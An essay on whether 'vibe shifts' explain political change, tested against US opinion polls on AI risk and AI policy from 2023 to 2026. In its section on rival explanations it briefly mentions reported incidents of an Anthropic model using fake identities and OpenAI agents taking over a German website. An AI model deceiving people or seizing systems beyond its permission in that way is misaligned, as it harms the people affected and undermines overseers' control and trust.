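Ganz tolerates vagueness more than Rothfeld does. He thinks a confusing period needs imaginative and speculative writing, and he doesn't want writers to demand data obsessively, but he expects them to say why and how something happened.

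### Sentiment that confirms itself

James Duesterberg, in a passage that Ganz reproduces, compares vibes to sentiment in financial markets. Investors' moods have always affected prices, but people used to think that reflection and public debate should keep them in check. Duesterberg believes that this has changed and that vibes are now "self-authorizing", meaning that a feeling counts as its own justification. The example is $TRUMP, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency with no business behind it that people buy because they expect others to want it.

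Duesterberg meant this as criticism, but it also suggests how a vibe shift could be a cause. The belief that the mood has shifted can lead people to act in ways that others then cite as evidence of the shift. Suppose a chief executive decides that the culture has moved right and closes the company's diversity program. A second executive reads about it, takes it as proof, and does the same. Neither has to know what customers or employees think. Klein described something similar in January 2025, when he called the run of corporate announcements a "vibes multiplier".

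Alexander Stern, features editor of the magazine Commonweal, reached the same conclusion in 2025. He wrote that reality is not the right measure of whether the vibe has shifted, because "The 'vibe shift' is the vibe shift." If that were entirely true, nobody could be wrong about whether the vibe had shifted.

Ganz extends the market comparison to suggest what limits a shift in mood. The economist Hyman Minsky described how investors in a boom stop asking what an asset is worth and borrow against its rising price, until they can't pay their debts and the price collapses. Ganz expected Trump's cultural momentum to end the same way. Elections and grocery prices test political moods in a similar way.

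Duesterberg also included "the fantasy of artificial general intelligence" (AI that can do most of what people can) among the beliefs that keep the stock market rising. The comparison is weaker there because people can give an AI system a task and see whether it succeeds, which they can't do with a memecoin.

### Who is doing the shifting

Ganz's main complaint is that saying the vibe shifted describes a change without mentioning anyone who made it. He calls himself something of a Marxist and wants to know who produces the vibes. His answer is an industry of podcasters, opinion writers and owners of websites and platforms. He argues that some of the richest people in the world, with great power over the media, changed their politics, and commentators then reported a mysterious change in the culture. "It's not that things are just happening, they are doing things," he writes.

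Ganz credits Klein and Jay Caspian Kang of the New Yorker with looking for mechanisms. Both examined the technology behind the change and offered provisional explanations. He was less impressed by Ross Barkan's essay in the New York Times, which announced the end of the resistance to Trump and of an era of "hyperpolitics" but, Ganz thought, interpreted neither. Hyperpolitics is the historian Anton Jäger's term for a politics of sudden mass protests and volatile emotions that leaves few lasting institutions behind. Ganz thinks it explains more than "vibe shift" because it points to underlying conditions. On Jäger's account, one should expect protest movements to vanish quickly.

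Monahan's figures from Texas are fair evidence against the strongest version of Ganz's argument. Musk owned X and had $200 million to spend, and his candidates still lost. Rich people evidently can't produce whatever public mood they like. They may have more control over elite opinion, though, and Ganz was writing mostly about the press and the people who appear in it.

The mood is still relevant even when the actors are named. The resentment Klein saw among executives explains what they wanted to do, but the mood helps explain why so many of them did it in the same few months.

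### Fashion and slower changes

In *How the right weaponised the "vibe shift"* (New Statesman, March 2025), Lee Siegel argues that the concept confuses the slow foundations of real change with "the tides of fashion". The Republican attack on government, for example, came after generations of conservative campaigning against taxes and regulation, and calling it a vibe shift makes it look sudden. Journalists had similarly announced the end of work on the basis of "quiet quitting" and the "Great Resignation".

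It is hard, however, to explain a sudden effect by a slow cause. Generations of campaigning against taxes don't explain why Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking at Meta in January 2025 rather than five years earlier. Siegel also concedes that it is hard to connect the conservatism of the 1990s, with its talk of family values, directly to the admiration some conservatives now have for the influencer Andrew Tate. The slow changes may set the general direction while fashion affects the timing and style. Farrell similarly thinks that much of politics is structural and that its basic framing changes far less often than commentators say, but that when it does change, the consequences can be enormous.

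Siegel's other charge is that Ferguson and others use the phrase as "more of a cudgel than an instrument of clarity". Anyone who announces a vibe shift is also telling opponents that they are out of date. Ganz was reminded of the months before the invasion of Iraq, when supporters of the war treated skeptics as old-fashioned people who hadn't understood the new era. The phrase makes it easy to forget that fashion has no bearing on whether a view is correct. But a writer can misuse an accurate description, so the charge counts more against people who use the phrase this way than against the idea that moods change.

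### Where the two sides part

The first disagreement is about whose opinion moves. Farrell and Rothfeld see evidence of movement among elites and trendsetters, while Cowen and Monahan think the wider public moved too. The best evidence for a wider shift comes from Yglesias, who notes that Trump did much better with voters under 30 than in his two earlier races and won young men by a large margin. Stern accepts that fatigue with the left's symbolic activism hurt Harris, but finds it much harder to say whether most voters had adopted right-wing cultural views. Someone can vote against a party because of food prices without caring about the culture war. Separating a change in votes from a change in cultural views would require surveys that asked the same questions before and after the supposed shift.

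They also disagree about whether mood comes before policy. Monahan's view resembles a favorite saying of the conservative publisher Andrew Breitbart, that "politics is downstream of culture". Stern objects that the left had great influence in universities and the arts for 25 years but achieved almost none of its traditional program of welfare, workers' rights and limits on corporate power. Klein treats the election as the turning point that let executives act, so in his account politics came first for at least part of the change. Yglesias thinks the shift would largely have continued even if Trump had narrowly lost.

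Monahan's own account of the 2026 midterms complicates his argument. He says they were about the Iran War, the collapse in support for Israel, inflation and gas prices. Going to war is a government decision, so in this case some of the policy came before the mood.

The remaining question is whether the term helps anyone forecast. In August 2024, after Harris had replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, a reader asked Cowen why the vibes had shifted back. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Have the vibes shifted back?* (2024) that they hadn't. Zuckerberg had called Trump "bad ass" without causing a scandal, and Cowen said such tolerance would probably grow. He was right, at least through the following January. But he also took the Democrats' upbeat new campaign, which had few policies, as a sign that they too had recognized the shift. He said the shift had never been about who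 would win, although his July post had begun by noting that Trump was the favorite. It is hard to think of a campaign that would have counted against the shift if Trump's lead and Harris's recovery both confirm it.

Klein's forecast of January 2025, that Trump's vibes were at or near their peak, was easier to test and held up well. He based it on the narrow Republican majority in the House and on quarrels within Trump's coalition over visas for skilled foreign workers. Ganz compared the mood to a financial bubble and expected a crash. Both men based their predictions on a gap between the mood and something outside it. Monahan has the fullest theory of how moods spread, but he says he had been dodging the question of what came next since 2021, and he answered it only after the midterms.

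## What the AI record shows about the two views

Monahan thinks a mood spreads from a few people to nearly everyone, while Farrell thinks vibes mostly reveal what an elite believes about the public. If Monahan is right, public opinion on AI should have followed elite opinion in 2025 and again in 2026, perhaps after a delay, whereas Farrell's view allows elites to have changed direction twice without the public changing its mind. Several American pollsters have asked about AI in the same words for years, so their results can be compared over time.

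### Whose opinion moved

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% in the summer of 2023, a few months before Bletchley. It has changed little since then. It was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew questioned 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

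Average concern held steady, but age groups moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. People over 65 were the most worried from the start, and the young nearly caught up with them, although one might expect the young to pick up a new mood first.

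Answers to other questions changed more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, just after the Bletchley summit, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). A year later, it was 36% of 1,110 adults in a survey with the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and was 45% among 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

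Public worry about AI fell by seven points on YouGov's question before the Paris summit. The later samples have margins of error of about four points, so the dip is probably real but its size is uncertain. This is some evidence for Monahan and Cowen, since the change was not confined to elites. But by June 2025 concern was back at its November 2023 level, while the Trump administration was still arguing for acceleration.

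The YouGov polls are not perfectly comparable. The 2023 figures come from one-day polls, while in 2026 YouGov asked the question after 29 others, many about possible harms from AI. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* also thought the wording probably biased the answers. A constant bias would affect the measured level of concern much more than the trend.

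Public pessimism about AI rose most clearly between the two swings. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults, found that 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. This supports Newton's claim that the public was turning against AI before September 2026, though worries about jobs seem to have contributed more than worries about extinction.

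People also used AI more as they came to dislike it. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. That fits Monahan's remark that people treat chatbots as a replacement for Google, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that they scorn using AI.

After the September alarm, Quinnipiac University asked again whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In its second release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of respondents expected more harm than good, almost the same share as in March.

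| Question (percent of Americans) | Pollster | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40 | | 31 | 39 |
| Concerned AI will end the human race | YouGov; 2024 from MarketingProfs | 46 (Apr), 43 (Nov) | 36 (Nov–Dec) | 37 (Mar), 43 (Jun) | 45 (Mar–Apr) |
| More harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | | | 44 (Apr) | 55 (Mar), 53 (Sep) |

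Politico's poll drew attention in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, about a week after Coxon's resignation post. Asked about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. 48% preferred to pause AI development and 31% to continue it.

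The combined 63% and YouGov's 45% in the spring came from different questions, so the 18-point gap doesn't show that fear rose by that much. Someone can think a risk is moderate without being concerned about it. Quinnipiac, which asked about concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", got 73%. Some of the difference between these figures must come from the wording.

Part of the public does seem to have changed its opinion. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. These figures don't show when liberals changed their minds, so they can't tie the change to that month's events.

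AI was also a low priority for voters. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that month that the pollster David Shor had found AI ranked 22nd among voters' issues. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion includes a comparison with climate change, where a survey found that over half of young people thought humanity was doomed, yet support for European green parties did not surge.

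On the whole, the polls fit Farrell's view better. YouGov's spring 2026 figure was within a point of its spring 2023 figure, although elite opinion had turned toward acceleration in between. And in April 2025, two months after leaders in Paris had moved on from safety, 69% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

### What came first

Monahan's claim that politics lags behind the mood depends on dates. Policy had begun to turn well before Paris:

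- By May 2024, France had chosen to call its meeting the AI Action Summit. Wildeford reads the name as evidence that France wanted to change the subject from safety to opportunity.
- In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI.
- On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.
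- On November 5, 2024, Donald Trump won the presidential election.
- On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later he signed a new one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, less than three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris.

If the mood changed in Paris, politicians led the change. Monahan could reply that it had begun earlier and Paris was only where everyone noticed it. An online movement called effective accelerationism had argued since 2022 for building AI as fast as possible, and the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In Monahan's scheme, the movement and Andreessen would be innovators and early adopters, and the politicians would have followed them.

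This is a reasonable reading, but it weakens his claim. Almost any policy has earlier enthusiasts, so politics will lag behind somebody. California's politicians were also divided, since the legislature had passed SB 1047 the month before Newsom vetoed it. And governments changed course even though the mainstream public, whose adoption is supposed to complete the cycle, never came to favor acceleration.

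The record before September 2026 is less favorable to Monahan's view. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

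The administration was therefore restricting models three months before the alarm, even though it wanted acceleration and Trump was still calling fears of extinction a hoax about a week after the alarm. Public worry had been rising since 2025, so the policy arguably came after the shift in public opinion but before the shift in elite talk. Nothing about the order or the export controls shows that public opinion prompted them, though, and national security is a more obvious motive.

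Congress behaved much more as Monahan would expect. On September 4, three days before Coxon's post, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that requests for hearings on the Hugging Face attack had disappeared into the "August recess void". Twenty representatives had signed a letter asking for hearings, but no committee was preparing to hold any. Hawley opened his inquiry on September 10. Two weeks after Irwin's report, Hashim and colleagues cited Republicans in close races who were departing from Trump's line, including Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who said AI development must slow down.

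The difference may come from how the two branches work. A president can sign an order in a day for reasons voters know nothing about, while members of Congress need colleagues' support, committee time and some sign that voters care. Monahan's rule describes legislators before an election fairly well, but it fails for the executive branch in both swings.

### Wildeford's forecast

In February 2025, many people took the Paris summit to mean that AI safety was finished as a political subject. Wildeford disagreed, writing that the vibes would shift again and that he expected the 2026 consensus to be "quite different". He wrote that discussion would eventually settle between the extremes, as he thought it had with COVID-19.

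He was right that the vibes would shift again, and his warning was useful to anyone who might have closed a safety program because of one summit. He also expressed a wish, writing that "we need the vibes to shift back", but he didn't predict when they would shift or in which direction.

He was also right that the consensus would be different in 2026, at least by September. This deserves less credit because, by his own account, the consensus had been very different in each year from 2022 to 2025. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted a new consensus every year and been right. It was sensible to expect the pattern to continue for another year, but the idea of a vibe shift adds little to that forecast.

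Wildeford's prediction that discussion would settle in the middle had not come true by the end of September 2026, but he set no deadline for this part either, so he may yet be right. Some people did hold a middle position. Altman explained that by "pacing" AI development he did not mean stopping it, and Quinnipiac found 47% of Americans for slowing down and 30% for stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people wanted AI slowed but not stopped. Politicians were further apart. Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, while Trump denied the danger. Voters were dividing by party too. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans.

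The yearly changes he describes also fit poorly with Monahan's theory that vibe shifts come every five or six years. Only 19 months separate Paris from the September alarm. Either these swings are too frequent to be vibe shifts in Monahan's sense, or opinion about AI changes faster than the wider culture.

Klein's method, looking for a gap between the mood and something outside it, was a better way to forecast the direction. In early 2025, elites were much more enthusiastic about AI than the public was in polls, which suggested that elite opinion, if it changed, would probably become less enthusiastic. The gap didn't help predict when this would happen, because it stayed about the same for the next year and a half.

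### Rival explanations

If changes of government caused the swings, what officials say should change around a handover, officials who stay in office should carry on as before, and there should be no swing without a handover. The American half of the first swing fits this well. Macron and von der Leyen don't fit, because they changed their message while staying in office. September 2026 doesn't fit at all, because the president was the same and his opinion had largely not changed.

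Alarming incidents are a better explanation for the September 2026 swing. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Irwin lists a British report on an Anthropic model that used several fake identities, and a case from May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. If incidents were enough, Congress should have reacted by September 4, but Irwin found it busy with the budget, the Iran war and the midterms. Incidents therefore explain the direction of the swing better than its timing. They also don't explain the swing at Paris, because no event before it had shown AI to be safe.

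The public's reaction was weaker than this explanation would suggest. After weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. A larger crisis might change that. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the magazine The Argument, recalled in a conversation it published that polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened.

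In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs proposed that public attention follows an "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists for some time before the public notices it. People then become alarmed, but also confident that someone can solve it, until they realize what a solution would cost. Interest then shifts to other subjects, even though the problem remains. Downs added that institutions created during the alarm often survive, and that a problem that has been through the cycle once can recapture attention later.

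Much of the AI record fits Downs's theory. Governments were alarmed at Bletchley, and by Paris they were weighing safety against lost investment. Britain's institute survived under another name, and the subject returned in 2026. Downs separates attention from the problem itself, so his theory can also explain why news coverage was heavy while Pew's polls barely moved. It implies that the September alarm will fade once voters see the drawbacks of a slowdown, such as losing ground to China. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% favored slowing down even if it meant losing ground to China, but that is easier to accept in a survey than in practice.

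In Christopher Wlezien's theory, from *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), people compare their preferred level of a policy, P*, with the level they think they have, P. Their demand for more is the difference, R = P* − P. When the government loosens its rules, P falls and R rises, even if nobody's preferred level has changed, much as a heater comes on when a room cools.

On this account, demand for AI regulation should have risen after January 2025, and it did rise slightly. The share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI went from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. But AI also became more capable over that year, which could have raised P* by itself, and we can't tell the two effects apart from these polls. The restrictions of June 2026 offer a better test, because they should have lowered demand. YouGov found 75% in favor of more regulation that spring,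 and asking the same question again would show whether demand had fallen. In September, Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted independent safety standards, which gives no sign of a fall, though most people had probably never heard of the June order. The theory is about the public, so it can't explain why elites changed first in 2025.

Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) comes closest to treating a mood as a cause. People hide opinions that they could suffer for expressing, and each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before it feels safe to join them. Suppose one engineer will speak alone, a second will speak after one other, and a third after two. Once the first speaks, the other two will follow. If the second engineer had needed two others, only the first would have spoken, although private opinion in the office would have been almost the same.

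This could explain why the resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had so little effect and Coxon's in September had so much. It would also explain why public statements could change within days while poll answers changed much less. The same process could have happened in reverse in Paris, if executives who had never cared much for safety commitments realized they could now ignore them in public.

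It is hard to find people who were hiding their views. Hubinger, Altman and Amodei had all given their warnings openly before. The best candidates are politicians and laboratory employees who kept quiet, but a politician who speaks up after the news changes may have been hiding a belief or may have just acquired it. Researchers could distinguish the two cases among laboratory staff by surveying them anonymously every few months.
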